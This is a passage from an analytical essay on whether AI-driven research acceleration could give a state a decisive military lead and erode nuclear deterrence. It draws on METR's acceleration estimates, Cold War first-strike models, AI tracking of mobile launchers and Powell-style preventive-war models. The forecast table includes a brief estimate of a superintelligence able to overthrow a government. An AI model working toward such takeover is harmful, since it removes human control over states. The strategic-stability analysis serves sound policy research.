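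The other reason is restraint, since most Americans wanted their soldiers home and President Truman did not want to start another world war against a recent ally. Historians can argue about which reason mattered more, and the answer changes the lesson for AI. If the United States was too weak to dominate, the case shows how long it can take to turn an invention into usable power. But if it chose not to, the case shows only how one government behaved, and a rival could hardly rely on the next leader to do the same.

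Theft also helped to end the monopoly. Soviet spies worked inside the Manhattan Project, which built the American bomb, and the first Soviet bomb closely followed an American design. Kokotajlo draws the opposite lesson from this case, because even with these spies the Soviet Union needed four more years. That was fast enough in the 1940s, but it would be far too slow if AI capability were doubling every two months, since the leader would improve by a factor of about 17 million in that time. No real technology is likely to keep up that pace for four years, but even one year of it would be a 64-fold improvement.

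The biggest difference between AI and atomic bombs is that a state with better AI can use it to do AI research, which could widen its lead. The American lead in atomic bombs could not grow this way because the bombs did not help anyone design better ones.

### How much does AI speed up AI research?

The best direct evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent more than eleven weeks at the American AI company Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. According to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

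The published part of the evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR added other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or its models are less tuned to benchmarks. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

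Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that public models alone could show one jump and an otherwise unchanged pace, and that the acceleration becomes clear only when the models Anthropic keeps for its own use are included. Rivals cannot rent those models, which is some evidence that a leader could keep its best research tools to itself.

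Doubling the pace of progress would widen a lead, but not dramatically. If capability had been doubling every twelve months and now doubles every six, a developer six months ahead goes from having 1.4 times its rival's capability to having twice as much. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the acceleration would put the ratio between 1.6 and 2.8. An eightfold advantage would require a sixfold acceleration.

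Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how much more research labour a doubled pace of AI progress implies. AI capability depends on both computing power and the efficiency of algorithms. If computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Improving algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two are equally important and computing power stays the same, doubling the output takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Cotra raised her estimate to about tenfold after allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Anthropic employees informally reported a gain of about twelvefold.

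Under the same assumptions, a sixfold acceleration would be hard to achieve. Algorithms would have to improve more than six times as fast, which would take more than 36 times the original research labour even if new ideas did not become harder to find. AI might supply that labour, since a company can run many copies of a model, but a shortage of computing power for experiments would hold back every copy. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so this finding is hard to assess.

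### Forecasts

The METR report changed some forecasts sharply. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that its forecasts had moved only slightly earlier. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, then gave even odds that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would arrive before 2029. In the group's November update, every author thought it would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. They calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's version of their August model had given that a chance of less than 4%.

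Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he said there is not enough evidence for a feedback loop in which AI improves itself many times over with a fixed supply of chips. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) takes a position between those of Erdil and the AI Futures Project.

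| Forecaster | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers | Probably in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Christiano, interview with Patel | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | 1 in 3 within a year, without a slowdown |
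| Patel | Superintelligence | By 2030 |
| Erdil, debate with Kokotajlo hosted by Patel | AI more competent than any human expert, after an explosive acceleration | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil, same debate | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

These forecasters are predicting different things, so their dates are not directly comparable. The AI Futures Project has also overestimated the pace of progress before. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in their AI 2027 scenario, a figure they later raised to 75%. Some people reject an imminent intelligence explosion altogether, including the writer Ramez Naam, whose argument Smith (2026) cites in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*

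The size of the gap matters more for strategic stability than any of these dates. If two states are six months apart when capability begins doubling every two months, the leader will become eight times as capable as its rival, whether the doubling begins in 2027 or 2040. If they are two weeks apart, the leader will become only about 17% more capable. A defence ministry can therefore learn little about the military balance from a forecast that AI will surpass every expert by 2028, unless the forecast also covers how far behind the rivals will be.

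### What would make the lead decisive

Gradual progress could still end in a decisive advantage, but three uncertain conditions would all have to hold. Capability would have to double several times before the follower could respond, the follower would have to fail to copy or steal the results, and the leader would have to turn its software into working forces before the gap closed.

These conditions are not independent, however. AI good enough to multiply the pace of research might also help the leader guard its secrets and build factories faster, which makes the combined probability higher than the product of the separate chances. The same AI would also help a follower that managed to steal it, and the follower might need to steal it only once.

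Against a nuclear power, the leader would also have to escape retaliation, which Katzke and Futerman treat as a separate condition for a decisive advantage. Rodriguez, summarising a podcast discussion, argues that even a 95% effective first strike would not change the stakes. Such a strike against 1,000 warheads would leave 50.

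## Can AI wear away retaliatory forces by degrees?

A state is unlikely to acquire a 95% effective first strike all at once, but it might get there over twenty years, as satellites pass overhead more often, software gets better at recognising missile launchers, and warheads land closer to their targets. No single improvement would end the rival's ability to retaliate, but together they might. Cold War strategists built models of this kind of erosion.

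### Cold War models of erosion

In October 1958 the American analysts McRae, Lowry and Harrison wrote *Stability*, a top-secret paper to prepare for talks with the Soviet Union on preventing surprise attack. They assumed that a rational aggressor would attack only if it could do critical damage to the enemy while keeping its own losses tolerable. They graded possible situations on a scale from 5 to −4. At 5, a state that attacked would suffer critical damage without inflicting any. At −4, either side could attack and do critical damage while suffering only tolerable losses. They concluded that stability gets worse as missiles improve, unless both sides also harden and rearrange their bases and strengthen their shelters and defences.

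Brito and Intriligator (1974), in *Uncertainty and the Stability of the Armaments Race*, described a missile war with differential equations. In their model, an attacker that fires at both missiles and cities always starts with the missiles and switches only once. If we leave out timing and rates of fire, the condition for deterrence is simple:

M − f × N ≥ h

The defender has M missiles and the attacker fires N at them. Each attacking missile destroys f of the defender's missiles on average, and the defender needs h survivors to inflict unacceptable damage in retaliation. If both sides have the same number of missiles, each needs at least h/(1 − f) missiles. The table sets h at 200, which was roughly McNamara's standard.

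| Missiles destroyed by each attacking missile (f) | Missiles each side needs | Extra missiles needed if f rises by another 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 400 | 8 |
| 0.8 | 1,000 | 53 |
| 0.9 | 2,000 | 222 |
| 0.95 | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | No number is enough | – |

Two states with 1,000 missiles each could still deter each other as f rose from 0.5 to 0.79, but they would lose their deterrents if it reached 0.81. They could restore them by building more missiles, but each further one-point rise in f would take more missiles to offset than the last. At 0.95, the defender would need another 1,000 missiles to offset a one-point improvement by the attacker.

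If each missile carries several warheads, f can exceed one. An attacking warhead with a 50% chance of destroying a silo that holds three warheads eliminates 1.5 warheads on average. Two equal forces of this kind cannot both be safe, however large they are, because whichever side fires first destroys more warheads than it uses.

In *Can Arms Races Lead to the Outbreak of War?*, Intriligator and Brito (1984) concluded, much as Schelling did, that a build-up can make war less likely and disarmament can make it more likely. They added that a race in weapon quality can make a crisis less stable. Most of what AI might add to a first strike, such as better tracking and guidance, belongs to that kind of race because it raises f.

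The 200-missile line is only a convenience. *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988), a RAND study, avoided such a line by comparing a state's losses if it strikes first with its losses if it waits and is perhaps struck. This comparison is close to the ratio F/S, where F is a state's loss if it strikes first and S is its loss if the enemy does. In its usual form, the RAND index multiplies the two sides' ratios. It equals one if neither side gains by going first, and it approaches zero as the gain grows. If both ratios are 0.75, the index is 0.56. If better tracking lowers one of them to 0.6, the index falls to 0.45.

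Kent and colleagues judged that the American and Soviet forces of 1988 were not unduly unstable. They also found that cutting the number of weapons would do little for stability and might reduce it, because weapon types and basing mattered more. An index of this kind can show gradual erosion, but it will hardly change while the attacker is still on the flat part of the damage curve.

### A hundred mobile launchers

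An attacker cares most about the chance that nothing survives, which averages can hide. Suppose a state has 100 truck-mounted launchers with one missile each, and an attacker has the same independent chance of destroying each launcher.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 | 1 in 5 billion |
| 90% | 10 | 1 in 38,000 |
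| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

An attacker that raises its chance of destroying each launcher from 80% to 95% cuts the expected number of survivors by three-quarters but still has almost no chance of destroying them all. To have a 90% chance of that, it can miss only one launcher in a thousand. If its leader would accept retaliation from up to two launchers, the chance of success rises from 12% to 92% as the chance of destroying each launcher rises from 95% to 99%, so most of the change still comes in the last few percentage points.

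Assuming that launchers fail independently is a strong assumption, because they share garrisons, roads, radio links and software. Suppose a cyberattack has a 10% chance of cutting all 100 launchers off from their orders, and that if it fails, the attacker has an 80% chance of destroying each launcher. On average 18 launchers can still fire, but there is a 10% chance that none can. If the failures were independent and the average were the same, that chance would be about one in 400 million.

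The attacker's own failures can also be correlated. Suppose its tracking software finds every launcher 95% of the time but has a hidden flaw that makes it miss them all the other 5%. The average number of survivors is still five, but the attacker now has a 95% chance of destroying every launcher, up from 0.6% when misses were independent, and a 5% chance of facing all 100 missiles.

Gradual improvements in AI could have a sudden effect if they exposed a weakness that many weapons share. The defender's best protection is a varied force, because submarines, bombers and missile trucks that rely on different communications are unlikely to fail together.

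### How AI could help an attacker

Land-based missiles survive an attack mainly because they are in hardened silos or because the attacker can't find them. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in "The New Era of Counterforce" (2017) that better guidance was making silos easier to destroy and better sensors were making hidden missiles easier to find. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), the political scientist Horowitz explains how AI could make mobile launchers even easier to find. Drones could watch the launchers for long periods, and software could combine the drones' images with other intelligence fast enough to track the launchers almost in real time.

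An attacker's speed matters because launchers move. A launcher that can drive at 50 kilometres an hour in any direction could be anywhere within an area of about 2,000 square kilometres half an hour after the attacker last saw it. After ten minutes the area is about 220 square kilometres, so cutting the delay by two-thirds reduces the area to search or destroy by almost nine-tenths. Roads and terrain would reduce the area further.

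Submarines are harder to find. Horowitz describes proposals to place sensors in narrow passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, to warn when a missile submarine passes through. The US Office of Naval Research has also run Task Force Ocean, which collected data about the sea and sought to train AI to track better than people can. But a submarine detected in a passage may be hundreds of kilometres away two days later, so occasional detection helps an attacker less than continuous tracking would.

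In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, the blogger pimpale makes a more ambitious case. In this scenario, AI does most of the research and design work for new weapons in the mid-2030s and cuts their cost by orders of magnitude. A state with a large enough lead in AI could then build satellites that track launchers and submarines, more accurate missiles, and about 100,000 interceptors in space. Pimpale estimates that the state could disarm a rival two to five years after gaining such a lead.

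Missile defence is essential to this plan because it can intercept missiles that survive the first strike. If a strike destroys 95% of the launchers and a defence stops 80% of the remaining missiles, the two together are 99% effective, so neither has to be perfect on its own.

On paper, today's US missile defences would probably stop a handful of simple missiles, but they can fail if those missiles carry cheap decoys. Pimpale puts the US arsenal at 44 interceptors, each with a 55% chance of success. If five missiles without decoys survived a first strike and the interceptors failed independently, the chance of stopping all five would be above 99%. If each missile released nine convincing decoys with its warhead, the defence would face 50 objects, and the chance of stopping all five warheads would drop to about 3%.

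Pimpale thinks a surprise attack would be easiest in peacetime, because Russia and China normally keep their mobile launchers in known garrisons and only a few of their submarines at sea. In a crisis, the attacker would have to find launchers that had already dispersed. So the strike is most feasible when the attacker has the least reason to attempt it. A worried defender could also keep more launchers on the road, which is much easier than putting 100,000 interceptors into space.

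The essay's timetable for AI is slower than the AI Futures Project's. Faster software would not remove the need to test, build and launch interceptors, and even by the essay's account, experiments would eventually limit the pace. The essay is one person's qualitative estimate, and much of the evidence that could confirm or refute it is secret.

Cyberattacks might achieve more at lower cost, since they could disable many weapons through one shared network. They are also the hardest form of attack to interpret, because an intruder only gathering intelligence might look much like one preparing for war. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports a warning from a US-China group of experts that an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network could leave either government only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked.

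### Why the last few percent are hard

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon starts his argument against a reliable disarming strike from what strategists call the nuclear revolution. A state usually had to defeat its enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities, but with nuclear weapons a much weaker state can threaten those cities directly.

Fearon's example is North Korea, which has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy. Its nuclear weapons let it deter an invasion by itself, whereas without them it would need a powerful ally to be safe from a determined great power. The thousands of extra warheads in the American arsenal make little difference. The outcome of a confrontation between nuclear states therefore depends less on which is stronger than on which is willing to run the greater risk of nuclear war.

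To undo nuclear deterrence, AI would have to make possible either a disarming strike or a nearly perfect defence. A disarming strike would have to hit submarines, missile trucks, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at almost the same moment. The effects of a cyberattack on the command network would wear off, so the attacker would have to follow it quickly with physical strikes or overthrow the government.

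Besides using decoys and disconnecting its systems, the defender could choose patrol routes at random or hide weapons on the seabed. If AI made the oceans transparent, missile submarines could patrol large lakes such as Baikal or Superior, where an enemy's submarine hunters could not follow. A state that faced an excellent missile defence could try to smuggle small bombs into the attacker's cities. Some of these measures would be very dangerous, so the world could become less safe even if deterrence held.

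Fearon also draws on Edward Geist's book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023). Geist argues that combining data from many sensors to find every weapon may be computationally intractable, even for a quantum computer, and that a defender can make the problem harder with decoys and other deception. However, a problem can be intractable in the worst case and still have good approximate solutions in most cases. An approximate solution still may not help an attacker that can tolerate almost no mistakes.

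Suppose 100 launchers hide among 900 decoys, and software recognises 95% of the launchers but mistakes 10% of the decoys for real ones. It would list 185 targets, which a large arsenal could easily attack. The five launchers missing from the list would survive however many warheads the attacker had. Better AI could miss fewer launchers, but the defender could use AI to design better decoys.

Horowitz also points to practical difficulties. An attacker has to track launchers across a large country, pass their positions to its own weapons and hit them before they move. Underwater drones have little room for batteries or sensors and communicate poorly through seawater. Even watching the British and Chinese submarines that must use known passages would take so many sensors that batteries and electronics would have to improve as well as AI.

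These objections make it unlikely that a leader could be sure of disarming a rival. They do much less to rule out AI raising the effectiveness of a strike from, say, 70% to 90%. Fearon accepts that AI could bring such improvements but doubts that they would tempt a leader to plan an attack in calm times. He worries more about a crisis in which two governments each fear the other will strike. He also expects the weaker side to strengthen its forces, which could carry its own risks.

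### What Chinese researchers fear

China has more reason to worry than the United States or Russia because it has a smaller arsenal. Mao Zedong wanted the bomb mainly to prevent nuclear blackmail, and he and his successors held that a "lean and effective" arsenal would be enough, according to the Center for Global Security Research's *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (2026). The Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes China's decades-long effort to secure a credible second-strike capability, so that it and the United States would remain vulnerable to each other.

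In November 2026 the New York Times correspondent Chris Buckley reviewed more than 100 recent Chinese studies and found that military researchers feared American AI would help find and destroy China's missiles (summarised in Stanciuc 2026, *China’s military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles*). Two researchers at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing wrote that the United States could cut its nuclear decision-making time to 90 seconds or less, from the traditional 15 to 30 minutes.

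A faster decision would give a launcher less time to move, though it would not help American forces find it. Suppose again that the launcher drives at 50 kilometres an hour and that the American missile takes half an hour to arrive. Cutting the decision from 15 minutes to 90 seconds would roughly halve the area where the launcher might be. If the missile came from a submarine ten minutes away, the area would shrink by almost 80%. The researchers' claim is therefore worrying for China even if it exaggerates how quickly an American president would decide to start a nuclear war.

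The studies probably do exaggerate the threat. They show what researchers at military institutions believe, or at least choose to publish, and those researchers may emphasise the threat to win money for their own programmes. China's leaders could hold a different view. But Gerald Brown, a former State Department analyst, told the Times that Beijing does think AI makes it much harder for its missiles to survive.

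The fear predates the current generation of AI. An article from the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, cites a scholar at China's National Defense University who wrote in 2018 that accurate conventional weapons could threaten an adversary's nuclear forces. AI seems to have made this fear worse because it could link the sensors and weapons that already worried Chinese analysts.

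### What states do before the threshold

A state can react before its deterrent fails. Missiles and submarines take years to build, so a cautious government will respond to what it thinks its rival might be able to do in ten years.

The most obvious response is to build more weapons. Stanciuc reports estimates that China has about 620 nuclear warheads and will have around 1,000 by 2030. The United States has about 1,800 deployed. Suppose that each Chinese warhead is a separate target and that the United States fires its whole deployed arsenal at them. Each American warhead would need about a 70% chance of destroying its target to reduce 620 Chinese warheads to 20, and about a 92% chance to reduce 1,000 to 20.

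China has also built about 320 missile silos in its northern deserts. Silos are easy to see from space, but hitting each one twice would take 640 warheads, more than a third of the deployed American arsenal. An attacker would need that many even if some silos were empty, unless it knew which ones. In Brito and Intriligator's 1974 model, attackers similarly waste missiles on silos that have already launched theirs.

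AI is only one possible reason for this build-up. The head of US Strategic Command warned of a Chinese "strategic breakout" in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) describes several other pressures on nuclear forces. The New START treaty, which limited American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor. In March, President Emmanuel Macron announced that France would enlarge its nuclear arsenal to strengthen the security of other European states. The United States is also working on Golden Dome, a plan for much stronger air and missile defences.

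Golden Dome revives the old worry that a defence might stop the few missiles left after a first strike. In *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, Kent and Thaler (1990) found that nationwide missile defences generally reduced stability between the superpowers. They thought that a limited defence against accidental launches or smaller nuclear powers might be harmless, but that even the first phase of the system the United States was then planning would probably exceed that limit. If AI is also improving the United States' ability to carry out a first strike, China could see a defence meant for North Korea as a threat to its own ability to retaliate.

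States can also spread their weapons out. In July 2026 China test-fired a missile from a submarine into the Pacific. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (2026) identifies it as probably a JL-2, which cannot reach the continental United States from waters near China. The Pentagon believes that China's submarines now carry the longer-range JL-3 instead. With a longer range, submarines can hide in more of the ocean and still reach their targets, which makes a surprise attack less attractive without anyone having to launch quickly.

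Launching on warning is more dangerous, because a false alarm could start a nuclear war. A state that launches while the enemy's missiles are still in the air does not depend on its own missiles surviving the attack. Brito and Intriligator also allowed for this by including the delay between a missile's launch and its arrival. Launching on warning can make f almost irrelevant in their condition, and it costs much less than a thousand new missiles.

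In September 1983 the Soviet early-warning system mistakenly reported an incoming American attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning false and reported a malfunction. One protection against such errors is to require two different kinds of sensor, such as radar and infrared satellites, to detect an attack before anyone acts. If each gave a false alarm on one day in a thousand, independently of the other, both would do so on the same day about once in 2,700 years.

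China is developing the radars and satellites it would need to launch a counterstrike before enemy warheads arrived. Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* warns that Chinese interest in merging data from different sensors, and optimism that AI can recognise false alarms, could undermine the requirement for two separate warnings. Software that merges the data might make fewer errors than either sensor alone, but if officers see only the combined result, a single flaw in the software could defeat both checks.

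AI could also make warning systems safer. Horowitz points out that leaders would have more time to think if software recognised a launch sooner. They could use that time to check the warning, but a frightened government might use it to make launching on warning more practical.

The last resort is to let machines do more of the retaliation. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter. According to most accounts, if it detected a nuclear attack and the General Staff did not respond, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and send up rockets to transmit the order. Perimeter did not use machine learning, and experts disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union fully deployed it. It addressed the fear that an enemy might kill the leaders before they could order retaliation, and AI could revive that fear.

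### Does a safe arsenal make a state careful with AI?

Horowitz argues that a government that trusts its second-strike capability has little reason to put unreliable AI into its nuclear forces, but one that fears losing that capability may accept the risk of an accident in return for speed or endurance. On this view, gradual erosion of retaliatory forces could make accidents more likely long before a disarming strike became possible.

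The contrast between the United States and Russia seems to support the idea. In 2022, the United States promised to keep a human involved in all actions critical to a presidential decision to use nuclear weapons, and its air force chose not to make the B-21 nuclear bomber uncrewed. Russia has pursued Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear torpedo, and Russian sources have discussed uncrewed nuclear bombers.

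But Russia deploys about as many nuclear warheads as the United States, so its ability to retaliate is hardly in doubt today. Horowitz explains its behaviour partly by its weaker conventional forces, which make it more dependent on nuclear weapons, a different cause from low confidence in a second strike. Fearon's explanation of Poseidon fits the claim better, because he traces it partly to Russian worries about American missile defence after the United States left the treaty limiting such defences.

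China fits Horowitz's claim less easily. Chinese researchers worry that their country's missiles are vulnerable, yet in November 2024 President Xi Jinping agreed with President Biden that AI must never replace human judgement in launching nuclear weapons (Shanahan, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*). The agreement may still be compatible with the claim, because China could leave the decision to launch to humans while relying heavily on AI for the information behind it, and Chinese interest in AI-assisted warning suggests that it might do so.

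A state's political system may matter as much to how it uses AI as its confidence in its second-strike forces. Horowitz notes that autocratic rulers often distrust their own soldiers and may welcome machines that let them control weapons from the centre. Russia, China and North Korea are all autocracies, so if they use AI more riskily than the United States or Britain, it will be hard to tell whether they did so because they feared losing their ability to retaliate or because they distrusted their soldiers. Horowitz treats the effect of second-strike confidence as an empirical question that the coming years will help to answer.

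Changes within one country would be more informative. China's government will probably remain autocratic while its arsenal grows and its submarines carry longer-range missiles. If Horowitz is right, China's interest in automated warning should weaken as those forces become safer from attack, unless American tracking improves just as quickly.

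## Can a slow shift in power cause a preventive war?

A state that expects its deterrent to weaken can build more weapons or attack while it is still strong. Before the First World War, German generals saw a reason to attack early because Russia was rebuilding its army and extending its railways. In December 1912 Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the German general staff, told the Kaiser that war was unavoidable and "the sooner the better". By 1914 German planners expected the Russian build-up to finish in about 1917. The shift Moltke feared would have taken years, though historians still dispute how much this fear contributed to the outbreak of war. If AI makes one state a little stronger than its rival every year, the rival might reason the same way.

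### Why the rising state's promises fail

Expecting to decline is not in itself a reason for a state to fight. At any moment there is a bargaining range of settlements that both sides prefer to war, and the rising state could offer one of them. The difficulty is that part of its offer has to be promises about what it will do later.

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) models a dispute between a rising and a declining state over a stream of benefits, such as the yearly income from a province. The declining state can fight now and lock in a share of all future income, so the rising state must offer at least as much to keep the peace. The rising state can hand over this year's income at once, but the rest has to come in later years, when it will be stronger and able to demand a new division. If the shift in power is large and rapid enough, the rising state is certain to want to break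 its promise. The declining state foresees this, so it fights now.

A slow shift in power can cause a preventive war even if both sides know exactly how likely each is to win and how much damage a war would do. The rising state's government may even intend to keep the bargain it makes, but no world court is strong enough to hold it, or its successors, to that bargain.

*War as a Commitment Problem* finds the same mechanism behind preemptive attacks and behind disputes over things that affect future bargaining power. High ground such as the Golan Heights is one such thing, because whoever gives it up will be weaker in the next dispute. Advanced AI chips could become another, since a state that settled a dispute by supplying them would strengthen its rival for the next one. Powell earlier found, in *The Inefficient Use of Power*, that large, rapid changes in relative power were behind several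 other kinds of costly conflict, including revolutions and civil wars.

### How large and how rapid?

A simple version of the model has four quantities. The rising state's chance of winning a war is p₀ today and p₁ next year. War destroys a share d of the prize. The discount factor δ measures patience, so if δ is 0.96, a benefit next year is worth 96% of the same benefit today.

On average, a war today gives the declining state (1 − p₀)(1 − d) of the prize. Next year the rising state could get p₁(1 − d) by fighting, so it will not settle for less, and today that claim is worth δp₁(1 − d). The most the declining state can hope for from peace is everything else. It therefore prefers war when

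(1 − p₀)(1 − d) > 1 − δp₁(1 − d)

which simplifies to

δp₁ − p₀ > d/(1 − d)

Suppose the rising state has a one-in-three chance of winning today, δ is 0.96, and war destroys 20% of the prize. The right-hand side is then 0.25, so p₁ has to be above 0.61, which means the rising state's chance of victory must increase by more than 82% in a single year.

Smaller changes leave plenty of room for a deal. If the chance rose from 33% to 40%, the rising state could claim about 31% of the prize in today's terms, leaving up to 69% for the declining state, which would get only 53% from a war. Most military uses of AI so far, such as faster targeting or better maintenance, are unlikely to change the odds between major powers by more than this in a year. If Powell's condition were the only thing that mattered, this would be a strong reason to think that gradual advantage is safer than sudden advantage.

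### Twelve years at 9%

The condition above compares this year with only the next one. In *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power*, Krainin (2015) allowed the shift to continue over any number of periods and found that slow but persistent shifts can also cause war.

If the shift takes k years, the rising state can hand over at most k years of income before it is strong enough to claim its full due. The condition becomes

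δᵏpₖ − p₀ > d/(1 − d)

where pₖ is the rising state's chance of winning after k years. The table keeps the same starting chance, patience and cost of war.

| Length of the shift | Final chance of victory needed | Average rise per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 61% | 82% |
| 2 years | 63% | 38% |
| 5 years | 72% | 17% |
| 8 years | 81% | 12% |
| 10 years | 88% | 10% |
| 12 years | 95% | 9% |
| 14 years or more | Impossible | – |

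A rise of 9% a year does not come close to meeting the one-year condition in any single year. In the first year, the rising state's chance goes from 33% to 36%. The declining state would accept that if the shift stopped there, but it knows that eleven more such years are coming and that each will leave it in a worse position to fight.

However, if the rising state's chance of winning grows by 9% a year for twelve years, it reaches about 95%. The slow shift that causes war in this model therefore makes the rising state almost certain to win. If its chance rises by 85% in one year, to 62%, war follows. The same rise spread over ten years does not cause war, because the declining state can collect most of the income in the meantime and still has a fair chance of winning at the end. Spreading a shift over more years therefore makes it safer, as long as the total shift does not grow.

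A state has more reason to fear an AI lead that keeps growing than one that stays small. A lasting 20% edge in effectiveness, which a rival could cancel with 10 to 20% more units, would not raise a state's chance of victory from one in three to near certainty. A lead that kept growing until nobody could resist it might do so, even if it took a decade.

Krainin also found that a shift may cause war only after some delay. Suppose both states expect a war before the shift is over, but the rising state's chance of winning only goes from 33.3% to 34% in the first year. Waiting that year reduces what the declining state can expect from war by about 2.6% of the prize. A year's income is worth 4% of the prize, so the rising state can pay the declining state to wait. Once the odds start to move faster, a year's income no longer covers the loss. Military AI could follow this pattern if slow adoption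 gave way to much faster progress, and peace in the early years would then be poor evidence that the rivals had avoided the problem.

The declining state's motive for war can also disappear before the shift in power ends. If the rising state's chance of victory grows by 10% a year for eleven years, the declining state prefers war to any peaceful settlement during the first three years. After that, so much of the shift has already happened that it does better by accepting the rest. A government that understood this might feel pressure to decide early, when it knew least about how far its rival would rise.

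Patience makes slow shifts more dangerous. With a discount factor of 0.99 instead of 0.96, a twelve-year shift needs to reach a final chance of only 66%, or just under 6% growth a year. A patient state gives less relative weight to income received during the shift, so that income compensates less for being weak later. A leader who expects to leave office in four years may care less about the balance of power in twelve, though generals and officials often stay longer.

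### When war destroys too much

For states that care about the future almost as much as the present, δ is close to one and the length of the shift drops out. Only the total rise in the chance of victory counts:

pₖ − p₀ > d/(1 − d)

| Share of the prize that war destroys | Rise in the chance of victory needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11 percentage points |
| 20% | 25 percentage points |
| 30% | 43 percentage points |
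| 40% | 67 percentage points |
| 50% | 100 percentage points |

Very patient states would fight over the 85% rise even if it took ten years, because it amounts to 28 percentage points and a shift of 25 is enough to make them fight. But a state that starts with a one-in-three chance of winning can gain at most 67 points, so if war destroys more than 40% of the prize, no shift in that state's favor is large enough to cause a war, however fast or slow it is. If war destroys half the prize, even a shift from certain defeat to certain victory will not cause a war.

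A nuclear war over a disputed island or province would destroy many times what the territory is worth, so the declining state would gain nothing by fighting before it grows weaker. The flat part of the damage curve therefore protects against preventive war as well as arms races.

The result assumes that war will be as destructive later as it is now, and AI could change that. Suppose war between two equal rivals would destroy 90% of the prize today, so each could expect only 5% of it from fighting. One of them then learns to disarm the other, which makes its victory certain and reduces the damage to 2%. From then on, it could demand 98% of the prize. With an annual discount factor of 0.96, if the other rival expected this shift in a year, it could still get about 6% by staying at peace, mostly from income in the meantime. If it expected the shift in six months, it could get only about 4% from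 peace and would do better to fight now.

No sane government would start a nuclear war over one or two percentage points, and many would think any nuclear war worse than submission. But the example shows that the danger comes from a fast shift, when a state could reasonably fear that its deterrent will collapse within months. Slow erosion would give it years to build more missiles or disperse them, which would keep war destructive for both sides.

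Limited war is the other exception. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon accepts that early users of advanced AI might seize territory that is not vital to its defender, much as drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. He also mentions that China might try to disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. If both sides kept such a war limited, it might destroy only a small part of what they were fighting over, so a shift of 20 or 30 points could be enough to make the declining side fight first.

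The risk of escalation makes preventive war less attractive. Suppose a conventional war would destroy 10% of the prize's value, and a nuclear war would do damage worth ten times the prize. A 3% chance of the conventional war turning nuclear would raise the expected destruction to about 40% of the prize's value. The strength of this deterrent depends largely on whether leaders believe the 3% risk is real. A government convinced that its rival would never use nuclear weapons over Taiwan would expect much less destruction.

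The model treats war as a single gamble that permanently settles the dispute, but many preventive attacks only delay the rival. After Israel bombed the Osirak reactor, for example, Iraq started a larger and more secret nuclear programme. Bombing a data centre would not erase what its owner's researchers know, so the attacker might face the same rival again a few years later. That makes preventive attack less attractive in practice than it is in the model. The model also leaves out allies, who can offset a shift in power without a war by joining the weaker side.

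### Investment that a rival cannot see

Powell and Krainin took the shift in power as given, as if it came from population growth or another process that nobody chose. But states choose whether to develop weapons, and they can be deterred from doing so. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro modeled this choice in "Known Unknowns" (2014).

In this model, a large and rapid shift in power should not happen if a rival can see the investment behind it. The state considering the investment knows that it would provoke a preventive war, so it does not invest, and peace holds. War becomes possible when investment is hard to detect. A state may then hope to present its new strength as an accomplished fact, and its rival, knowing this, may attack on suspicion alone.

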